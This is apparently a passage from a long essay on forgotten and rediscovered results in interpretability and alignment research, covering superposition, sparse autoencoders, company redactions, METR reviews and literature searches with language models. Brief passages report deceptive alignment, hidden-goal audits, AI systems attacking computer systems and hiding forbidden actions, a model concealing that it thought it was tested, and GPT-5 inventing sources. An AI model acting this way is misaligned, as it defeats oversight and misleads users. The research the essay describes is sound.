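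- **Polysemantic neurons**, which respond to several unrelated things. Casper thought that earlier researchers had studied much the same problem as "entanglement".
- **Contrast-consistent search**, a 2022 method that uses a language model's internal values to tell true statements from false ones. Casper classed it as a kind of probing, and noted that its paper does not discuss the literature on probing.
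- **Softmax linear units**, which make neurons in a layer compete so that each is easier to interpret. AlexNet had already used a form of competition between neurons in 2012.
- **Circuit analysis**, which explains part of a network as a small algorithm. Casper compared this to program synthesis, an established field whose methods cope badly with large problems, and pointed to work on extracting decision trees from networks.
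- **Deceptive alignment**, in which a model behaves well only to hide its real aims. He considered detecting it almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, hidden triggers that an attacker plants through the training data.

Commenters on the forum disagreed about how much this proved. One thought it reasonable to recommend the program synthesis literature but much too strong to call circuit analysis a reinvention of it. Another objected that deception is vaguer than a trojan, because it depends on how a model reasons and may not change its behaviour much. A supporter added that causal scrubbing, a way to test explanations of a network, seemed close to work on causal abstraction that Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts had been publishing since 2020.

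Someone else defended reinvention, arguing that a new framing can be valuable. Casper, who posts as scasper, agreed that it sometimes is, but said the work on superposition had "created generational confusion and insularity that are harmful". Merton's view that duplicated discoveries are more likely to be noticed gives the defence some support, though a second version helps people find the first only if somebody connects the two.

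Casper's examples are rarely rediscoveries in the strict sense. Program synthesis and circuit analysis have a difficulty in common, but not a finding. On polysemantic neurons, Casper thought the early papers' authors knew the entanglement literature but had not engaged with it, so that case fails the fourth test by his own account. Contrast-consistent search is a better example of a missing connection, because probing researchers had already trained probes without ordinary labels.

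### Two communities with the same subject

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) explain how such gaps arose. Researchers in natural language processing had been publishing analyses of what language networks learn about grammar since at least 2016, and in 2018 they started a workshop, BlackboxNLP, that quickly became popular. Machine learning researchers paid this work little attention. At one leading conference in 2020, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the ACL conferences.

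Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" that year for his work on image classifiers. He wanted to distinguish it from saliency maps, which typically use the input gradient to highlight the pixels that affect an answer. The new approach filled a gap in computer vision. But in 2021 Olah's group, by then at the AI company Anthropic, turned to language models, where NLP researchers were already pursuing similar goals with similar methods.

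The word "mechanistic" then acquired several meanings. Strictly, it refers to explanations that identify causes inside a network, but people also use it for any study of a network's internals, for the work of one community, or for interpretability in general. When it refers to the community, readers can learn from the label who wrote a paper but little about the methods used.

Activation patching is the clearest of Saphra and Wiegreffe's cases of rediscovery. A researcher copies internal values from one run of a network into another and checks whether the answer changes. A popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited the technique to a 2022 paper, although two groups, led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger, had used it on neural networks in 2020. Sparse coding had interested NLP researchers since at least 2018, before it became central to mechanistic interpretability. In 2023 the NLP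 researcher Jacob Andreas joked that the time of year "when we reinvent probing" had come again.

The earliest papers on the newcomers' reading lists were often from 2021 or 2022. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some opposed publishing it because it might speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Many NLP researchers therefore didn't know the other community existed. The two groups were active at the same time but communicated poorly, whereas a long gap separated Vasconcelos from Nguyen and colleagues.

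Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the older community, and some of their evidence is complaints on social media. But the dates for activation patching are easy to check, and Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers for work they think deserves it, such as the discovery of induction heads. These are pairs of components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. Earlier work had described such components individually, but not how two of them work together.

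### How superposition works

Superposition was Casper's most detailed example, and related ideas long predate the literature on entanglement. Superposition is the idea that a network can represent more features than it has units by storing them in overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "contains a car", and its direction is the pattern of unit values that represents it.

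Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then recover the original:

h = Wx and x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, and b holds one bias per feature.

Suppose two hidden units store five features, each either 0 or 1. The features' directions can point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72° apart, and cos 72° is 0.31, so an active feature adds 31% of its strength to its neighbours' readings. It lowers the readings of the other two features, whose directions are 144° away. If each direction has a squared length of 1.447 and each bias is −0.447, a single active feature gives a reading of 1 for itself and 0 for the other four, so the two units store all five features without error when only one is active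 at a time.

This works only when one feature is active at a time. If two non-neighbouring features are active together, both of their readings drop to 0, and the inactive feature between them reads 0.45.

In the experiments, the best arrangement depended on how often the features were active. When every feature was always present, a network with two hidden units kept the two most important features and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it used the pentagon. Features moved into or out of superposition abruptly, which Elhage and colleagues compared to a phase change in physics. They also showed that a network with 40 neurons could compute the absolute values of more than 40 superposed features, though with some error.

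"Toy Models of Superposition" found preliminary evidence of a link between adversarial examples and superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Because the reading of each feature picks up a little of many others, an attacker can shift it by making small changes to all of them, much as small changes to many pixels add up in a weighted sum.

### Coarse coding, tensor products and sparse coding

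In a 1986 chapter on distributed representations, Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart considered how a network might record a point's position on a plane. The obvious method gives each unit its own small patch. In coarse coding, each unit instead responds to any point within a large circle, and the circles overlap, so the combination of active units identifies the position. Doubling the radius of every circle means that a line across the plane crosses about twice as many circle boundaries, so the network can distinguish about twice as many positions along the line with the same number of units.

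Wide circles also have a drawback. If several points lie close together, they activate overlapping groups of units, and the active units do not reveal which combination of points is present. Hinton and his co-authors concluded that coarse coding works only when the features are sparse. The pentagon fails for the same reason when two features are active at once. But Hinton's features were positions in a continuous space, and a designer chose the circles, while Elhage's networks learned directions for unrelated features.

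Paul Smolensky's tensor products, from 1990, are closer in their mathematics. He wanted to show that a network could represent structured information, such as who bit whom. He gave each participant a vector f and each role a vector r, multiplied them to get a table of numbers, and added the tables together:

T = Σᵢ fᵢrᵢᵀ

This is the same kind of sum that Schmidhuber's fast weights hold. Multiplying T by the vector for "biter" retrieves who did the biting, and the answer is exact if the role vectors have unit length and are at right angles to each other. If there are more roles than dimensions, the vectors must overlap, and the answer about one participant includes part of another. For two roles 72° apart, like neighbours in the pentagon, that part is 31%. Smolensky showed that accuracy declines gradually as the network stores more. He called adding the tables together superposition, but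 he designed the code by hand, whereas Elhage and colleagues asked whether training would produce one.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field supplied the method for separating the features again. In 1996 they described small patches of natural photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns dᵢ, with as few patterns as possible active in each patch. They minimised

‖x − Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

where x is the patch, aᵢ is the strength of pattern i, and S is a penalty on active patterns. The learned patterns looked like short edges at various angles, similar to what some cells in the visual cortex respond to.

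To apply this to superposition, a researcher replaces the photograph with a network's internal values, so that each pattern dᵢ becomes the direction of a possible feature. Elhage and colleagues called this "a relatively standard sparse coding problem" and thought the main obstacle was scale, because a large language model could require a table of millions of neurons by billions of words. Sparse autoencoders make sparse coding more practical by using an extra trained layer to compute the strengths aᵢ in one pass, instead of searching for them separately for every input.

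### What was new, and who got credit

*Toy Models of Superposition* states that feature superposition "isn't a novel idea" and relates it to population codes in neuroscience, to disentanglement, and to compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering lists of numbers that are mostly zeros from a few measurements. However, it cites a later review by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, not the 1986 chapter, as its example of the use of "distributed representation" in deep learning.

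Elhage and colleagues describe their focus on how often features occur together as a notable difference from the neuroscience they had encountered. The 1986 connectionist chapter had already treated co-occurrence as a basic limit on coarse coding.

Elhage and colleagues revived an older idea, whose history they acknowledged, but their main findings were new. Earlier writers had designed overlapping codes or speculated that networks used them. Elhage and colleagues showed that ordinary training produces such codes in a simple network, and under what conditions. The closest earlier work is a 2016 study by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language program. They found that the embedding of a word with several meanings is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the separate meanings, and used sparse coding to recover about 2,000 directions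 from 300 dimensions. They also used the word "superposition", but did not explain how the arrangement depends on sparsity.

Casper's comparison with entanglement is less exact. Suppose two features lie along the two diagonals of a plane whose axes are two units. Both units respond to both features, so the features are entangled, but there is no superposition because there are only two features in two dimensions. Disentanglement research also usually assumes that a few important variables explain the data, while superposition matters most when there are many rare ones. Casper acknowledged that the 2022 paper discussed related work much more thoroughly than its predecessors from 2017 and 2020.

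People still use the toy model. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) used weight decay, a standard training setting that shrinks or enlarges the weights, to vary the amount of superposition in the model.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

After 2023, sparse autoencoders became a standard tool for interpreting language models. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers mostly judged an autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructed the model's activations. That accuracy is easy to improve, but it does not measure whether the features the autoencoder finds are useful.

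*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with older methods on probing, a practical task. A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal values to predict something about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. An ordinary probe uses the internal values directly. The alternative probe used either the 16 or the 128 autoencoder features whose average strength differed most between the two classes.

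"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compares probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, keeping whichever probe does best on a validation set for each task. Adding autoencoder probes to five standard methods should improve results if the autoencoder's features carry useful information. With plenty of training data, this procedure selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new examples fell slightly. The autoencoder probes also brought no overall gain with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

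They often did worse on unfamiliar data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99 on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the score dropped to 0.64 because the feature responded only to the English words. A reader could not tell this from an automatically written label such as "mentions of living rooms".

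An earlier study by Anthropic researchers had found a small advantage for autoencoder probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. When their autoencoder probes used only the last word of each text, they beat the standard probes on 2.2% of datasets. With features from the whole text, they won on 19.6%, but this fell to 8.7% once the standard probes could also use the whole text. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so a few datasets either way would change them noticeably. Still, the pattern illustrates well how a weak comparison can create an apparent advantage.

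The same thing happened during their own project. An autoencoder feature picked out ungrammatical sentences that were labelled as grammatical in a well-known dataset. This looked like a success until they found that an ordinary probe picked them out too.

NLP researchers had learned a similar lesson several years earlier. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, badly designed probes in 2018 and 2019 could seem to extract more information from random word vectors than from trained ones. Researchers responded with stricter controls. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders can also find interpretable-looking features in transformers with random weights. Researchers who knew the earlier debate would have had a reason to run this check as soon as sparse autoencoders became popular.

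Results on steering, which means changing a model's internal values to influence its output, are more mixed. *AxBench* (2025) found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that on the same benchmark autoencoders can come close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights. However, they needed a supervised procedure to select and label the features, and part of the original appeal of sparse autoencoders was that they find features without labelled examples.

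Autoencoders may be more useful when investigators do not know what to look for. The March 2025 issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* summarises an experiment in which teams searched a language model for a goal that its trainers had hidden. In a later analysis of eight techniques, autoencoder features and searches of the training data worked best. The 113 probing tasks, by contrast, each came with labels for a known property. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" in June 2026.

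### A forgotten subsection

By late 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped introduce superposition to interpretability, no longer believed the original evidence for it. In 2020, he, Olah and others had published an example from the image classifier InceptionV1, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They assumed that later neurons would recover the car from this mixture. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports that no later neuron does, and that he knows of no second published example.

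He blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's late layers on the network's design and on weak tools for studying it. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B suggests that about 90% of its neurons have one main job in each direction, positive or negative, and another 7% have two related jobs.

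His alternative explanation is that a neuron starts by detecting one feature and later detects related ones too. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". The idea first appeared in what he calls "a forgotten subsection" of a 2021 paper he co-wrote. If he is right, the field lost track of a useful finding within five years, even though the people who published it were still working on the same question.

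That remains uncertain. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on how weak a response he counts and what he considers a single job. His argument also does not contradict the toy-model results, since Elhage and colleagues had warned that it was very unclear how far those results applied to real networks.

A second article from Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, reported that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in some language models raised their prediction error by only 2.9%. testingthewaters (2026) replied in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that people had originally wanted interpretability to explain unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron that looks simple on ordinary text may not look simple in those situations, which closed-set evaluation also fails to test.

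### From complete explanations to useful tools

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues hoped that researchers would eventually list every feature in a model. Researchers could then try to show that the model would never deliberately deceive anyone, rather than only that no one had observed it doing so. This goal resembled formal verification more than testing.

Confidence in this plan weakened over the next few years. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) report that Google DeepMind made the work a lower priority in March 2025, but that a month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), DeepMind's team confirmed that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions would directly help with safety.

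Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, by breaking networks into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account had proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

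Lindsey's reasons are largely practical. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's output may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were computing at the time.

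One of the newer methods translates a model's internal activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct them from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model appeared to believe it was being tested but did not say so. Subhash Kantamneni had also co-led the 2025 comparison with probes.

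Early rule extraction researchers had met a comparable limit, because a faithful description of a complicated network may be too long to read. But they worked on much smaller networks and often cared only about matching the network's answers, while Anthropic's team wanted to explain how the network computed them. Lindsey was also responding to urgent safety problems that nobody had in the 1990s. The older work gave reasons to expect difficulty, but it could not have shown how well the approach would work in large language models.

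Fidelity is a more useful point of comparison. Bushnaq (2024) complained in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that papers on sparse autoencoders reported their errors in a way that made them look small. He estimated that replacing one layer's values with an autoencoder's reconstruction made a language model predict text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Others replied that converting the error into computing power is hard to do precisely, but agreed that the usual measure could make the results look better than they were. Similarly, the high overall fidelity of Towell and Shavlik's rules hid how rarely they reproduced the network's mistakes.

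## Keeping alignment results findable and usable

Researchers have proposed many ways to keep findings like Cammarata's "forgotten subsection" from getting lost, but they have tested few of them. A remedy for one cause of forgetting may not address another. For example, a better archive would not have helped Nguyen and colleagues, who already cited the LeNet-5 paper.

### Glossaries and surveys

One remedy for changed vocabulary is a glossary that lists old terms beside new ones. An entry for "out-of-distribution input" would include older names such as "rubbish" and "fooling image". It should also record which inputs researchers tested under each name, because a method that rejects random patterns may accept handwritten letters or photographs.

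Alignment researchers are beginning to share a vocabulary. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey, sorts the field's aims into robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. It uses "forward alignment" for training a system to be aligned, and "backward alignment" for checking and governing the result. It describes alignment as a field with a shared goal but no shared method, which is a good reason to expect problems with terminology.

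*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) notes that naming conventions differ within the field and summarises a 2022 analysis by Kirchner and colleagues, who found five clusters in the alignment literature. Adversarial training appears in two of them, one for systems that act in an environment and one for classifiers and other tools. Someone who follows only one of these clusters may therefore miss work on the same problem in the other.

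A glossary of synonyms cannot supply a definition that the field lacks, such as one for "values". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) analyses 94 alignment papers and finds that the literature has hardly examined what human values are, or whose values AI should follow.

Glossaries also need upkeep. Raemon's Alignment Forum wiki entry *Distillation & Pedagogy*, last updated in August 2020, explains why newcomers need clear accounts of research. That advice probably still holds, but an interpretability glossary from the same month would not contain contrast-consistent search, which dates from 2022.

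Surveys can also connect old and new terms, if people read them closely. In 1961 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked a question about integrals along a path. A 1984 paper answered it as part of a more general result about "subharmonic" functions, without mentioning Erdős or his question. A 256-page survey later pointed out the connection on page 27, but Thomas Bloom's public database of Erdős's problems still listed the question as open in 2025. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke recount this in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025).

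### Forums, blogs and archives

Much alignment research first appears on forums, blogs and company websites. No reliable figure seems to exist for how much of it appears nowhere else, and counting documents would not provide one. Suppose a collection holds 600 forum posts and 400 papers, so that posts make up 60% of the documents. If 200 of the posts summarise papers in the collection and another 250 are questions or announcements, only 150 contain results of their own. The forum-only share of the results is then 150 out of 550, or 27%. To find that share, somebody would have to read the posts and match them to papers.

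The answer also depends on what counts as alignment. If robustness is one of the field's aims, as in the 2023 survey, thousands of papers on adversarial examples belong to it and the forums' share shrinks. Estimates of the field's growth also depend on this definition. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog cite figures for machine learning as a whole, where submissions and accepted papers more than quadrupled between 2011 and 2021, but alignment research could have grown much faster or slower.

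Informally published results can survive. The best evidence that Linden and Kindermann reached network inversion independently is a 1992 Usenet post, which is still usable because somebody kept a copy. A web page lasts best if it has a date, a named author, a permanent identifier and a copy kept by someone other than the author.

*Distill*, an online journal for machine learning, gave its articles permanent identifiers and put their source files on a public site where readers could see every change. ML Anthology, an outside index, now lists the journal's five papers from 2017 on its page *Distill 2017*, including the one on feature visualisation by Olah and colleagues. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes its reviews on a blog but attaches a ready-made reference to each one. Posts on a company's own site are at greater risk because the company can move or rewrite them.

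### Research debt

*Distill* existed mainly to improve explanations. In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) compared badly explained research to the technical debt programmers build up when they write software in a hurry. Research debt is the explaining and digesting that nobody has done, so every reader has to do it alone.

Their argument rests on a simple cost formula. If N people are trying to understand one another's ideas, the cost to each person is roughly

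a + bN

where a is the effort of explaining one's own idea and b is the effort of understanding somebody else's. Suppose a is 20 hours and b is 2 hours. In a field of 50 people, each spends 120 hours, and in a field of 500 each spends 1,020. If everybody puts in 40 hours of explaining and this halves the time each reader needs, the totals fall to 90 and 540 hours. Better explanation therefore pays off more as a field grows. Olah and Carter thought that when the cost gets too high, people specialise and the field fragments.

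"Research Debt" (2017) attributes poor explanations to effort and incentives rather than to a wish to be obscure. Explaining an idea well can take as much work as discovering it, and people who did this work had no career path because others did not see it as a research contribution. *Distill*, the journal that published the essay, was supposed to change that, but its volumes in ML Anthology stop at 2021. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025), which looks for successors to the journal, already misdates its launch to 2018.

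Poor exposition does not convincingly explain why early robustness results were forgotten. Vasconcelos explained very clearly why networks accept rubbish inputs, but few people saw the explanation. Good explanations of new work can even make older work harder to notice, because newcomers then have less reason to look further.

A review needs to trace the history of ideas as well as explain them. Annual reviews of technical safety work, such as the "shallow reviews" published since 2023, help people keep up with current projects, but tracing an idea's origin requires a different kind of document. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog examined more than 40 works on the history of machine learning and judged long literature surveys the most reliable for assigning credit, though shallow on each topic. They want conferences to open history tracks and fund historical research. The computer graphics association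 SIGGRAPH already has a history community and welcomes historical papers at its yearly conference.

A living review is one that its editors keep updating. Bloom's database is similar, but organized by question instead of topic. According to Quanta Magazine, he started it in 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. Each problem has its own page with a status and a discussion thread, so anyone who finds an old solution knows where to report it. Epoch AI reported that by 2026 the database held 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. An equivalent for robustness might have a page for the question "Does a classifier trained only on its own classes reject everything else?", with results from 1989 onwards.

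### Replication and old failures

Researchers get little credit for carefully repeating old experiments. *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (2024) quotes a complaint that good experimental science in the field suffers from a "perceived lack of legitimacy". The paper attributes this to a general lack of awareness, not deliberate misconduct, and predicts that the amount of unreplicable research will keep growing unless this changes. In *The worst of both worlds*, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues compare the errors behind these worries with those behind psychology's replication crisis.

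Replication also makes forgotten results easier to find. Someone who sets out to repeat an experiment has to name it, so the original paper gets a citation and new readers. An accidental replication, like the one by Nguyen and colleagues, doesn't direct readers to the earlier paper.

Programmers have a cheap way to remember failures. After fixing a bug, they add a regression test, a small program that raises an alarm if the bug ever comes back. A similar suite for image classifiers could include:

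- random noise with large pixel values, which fooled the maxout network in 2014
- handwritten letters, for a network that reads only digits
- noise altered by one gradient step
- a fresh evolutionary search for fooling images

The last two tests should include the search program, not just the images it once produced. Nguyen and colleagues retrained digit networks 15 times, and the networks learned to reject their old fooling images but still accepted new ones. An obvious test for interpretability tools is to run them on a network with random weights and see whether they still report meaningful features.

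There is little direct evidence that such test suites preserve knowledge, but the Caffe version of LeNet suggests how they might. It left out the RBF units and the rubbish class. If its programmers had inherited a test that fed the network noise, that test could well have exposed the omission.

### Results held inside companies

Archives and test suites can preserve only the results people submit. If a company never publishes a result, outsiders may repeat the work or rely on a method that the company's employees already know is unsafe.

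Companies can also lose their own results. When the only employee who remembers an unpublished experiment leaves, the files may remain on a server where nobody knows to look for them. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog warn that future historians of machine learning will also have limited access to information that companies and governments keep secret.

Outside reviewers offer a partial remedy when companies withhold information from public reports. For its March review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, METR (2026) received a version with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated at the outset that redacted information had not been important to its conclusions, except where noted.

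Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, working from the internal version of a later Anthropic report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore know that these examples exist and that they suggest weaker monitoring, but cannot study them.

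METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published sixteen days later, gave readers less information. It assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is why other researchers would want to see it.

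One known difference between the public and private versions is how they describe the speed-up. Anthropic's public report in August put it at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and called a factor above two plausible. The public wording left out this uncertainty, though it was not false. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

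Anthropic's reason for redacting deserves some weight, since helping every developer move faster could be dangerous. But research details that would help a rival in 2026 will probably be of little use by 2031, so companies could deposit the full evidence with an archive and set a date for its release.

### Searching with language models

Language models might weaken several causes of forgetting, because a researcher can search by describing a finding without knowing what earlier authors called it. In an early test in October 2025, Sawhney and Sellke, who was then working for OpenAI, asked GPT-5 to search for existing solutions to every Erdős problem that Bloom's database listed as open. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten and notable partial progress on ten others.

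Some of these would have been very hard to find by keyword. One question came from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, and GPT-5 Pro found the answer on the first attempt, from a screenshot of the problem's web page. The solution to another was a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper that even a published review of the paper did not mention. Most of the work behind it was in a 1959 paper in German, and GPT-5 translated and explained the proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could check them.

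The model had not solved these ten problems, and checking what is new soon became the main difficulty. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave the 700 problems still listed as open to Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Of the 200 answers that people could mark right or wrong, 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those answered a trivial or misread version of the question. Eight of the other 13 were already in the literature. At one point nine had seemed new, but the number fell to five as the researchers found more old papers and consulted more experts. This search took longer than any other step.

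These eight problems also allow a rough estimate of how much the October search missed. If all of them were on Bloom's site at the time, GPT-5 found at most ten of 18 existing solutions, or 56%. Bloom, Terence Tao and others have since posted failed searches on the site, which Sawhney and Sellke call a "soft certificate" that no solution is in print. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a solution exists and a search finds existing solutions 56% of the time. After one failed search, the chance is still

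(0.20 × 0.44) / (0.20 × 0.44 + 0.80) ≈ 10%

A second search with the same model will lower it by less than this formula implies, because the model will tend to miss the same papers again.

For three of the eight, Aletheia had produced its own solution before people found the earlier one. Feng and colleagues read its reasoning logs and saw no sign of copying, so these look like rediscoveries. But the model may have learned the solutions during training, directly or through other texts. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". Because of it, whether an author knew the source is even harder to determine for a model than for Rumelhart or Hinton.

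Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. It first gave several faulty arguments and invented a web discussion in which one of the two researchers had supposedly asked the same question. It then produced an elegant proof, which delighted them until they learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. When somebody later asked GPT-5 Pro whether it knew anything about the question, it named Alon's paper. The stronger model may explain part of the difference, but the wording probably mattered too, since the first request was for an answer and the second was for what people already knew.

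Invented references seem to be a smaller problem than they were. Sawhney and Sellke saw none in their searches, although the model sometimes exaggerated partial progress. The mathematician Timothy Gowers found them rare in GPT-5. It once gave him a paper that did not exist. When he complained, it gave him a real and highly relevant paper, but with the wrong authors' names.

AI-written papers could undo some of these gains. If a model reproduces a known result without citing its source, later authors can copy the paper's incomplete reference list. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* notes that many AI solutions to Erdős problems proved less original than they had seemed. Feng and colleagues want people to write mathematics papers even when the mathematics comes from a model, because only people can take responsibility for giving credit. Formal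 proof checkers do not catch missing credit, because a copied proof is still valid.

Robustness research is also harder to search than mathematics. A proof either settles an Erdős problem or does not, whereas "networks are overconfident on strange inputs" loosely describes thousands of papers. A model can suggest candidate papers, but somebody still has to read them and check whether their questions and findings match the result being searched for.

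### From "out-of-distribution detection" to 1989

Suppose a researcher who knows only today's term wants the earliest work on training networks to reject rubbish. The two targets are Linden and Kindermann's 1989 paper and Bromley and Denker's from 1993. Titles and reference lists show where different searches would lead:

| Search words | Paper they match | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| out-of-distribution detection, outlier exposure | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2019 | No credit to either target |
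| fooling images | Nguyen and colleagues, 2014 | The 1998 LeNet-5 paper, which describes a rubbish class |
| adversarial examples, rubbish class | Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | The LeNet-5 paper again |
| rejection, handwritten digits, rubbish | Bromley and Denker, 1993 | First target |
| spurious inputs, MLP | Vasconcelos and colleagues, 1995 | Vasconcelos's thesis, which discusses both targets |
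| inverting image representations | Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014 | Linden and Kindermann, 1989 |

A reader can find the 1993 paper in two steps, by noticing the word "rubbish" in the 2014 appendix and searching for it together with "handwritten digits". The 1989 paper is harder to find because its title, "Inversion of multilayer nets", contains none of the words anyone has used for the problem. A searcher needs to know Vasconcelos's term or suspect that inversion is relevant.

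A language model can find older work more directly if the request describes the finding and sets a date limit: "Which papers before 2000 reported that a neural network trained to recognise digits confidently classifies random patterns, or trained it to reject them? Include work that uses other terms." The date limit keeps modern papers from crowding out older ones. The researcher should then open each paper to confirm that it exists and contains the finding, follow its references back, and repeat the request in a new session with different wording, such as "negative examples" or "counterexamples".
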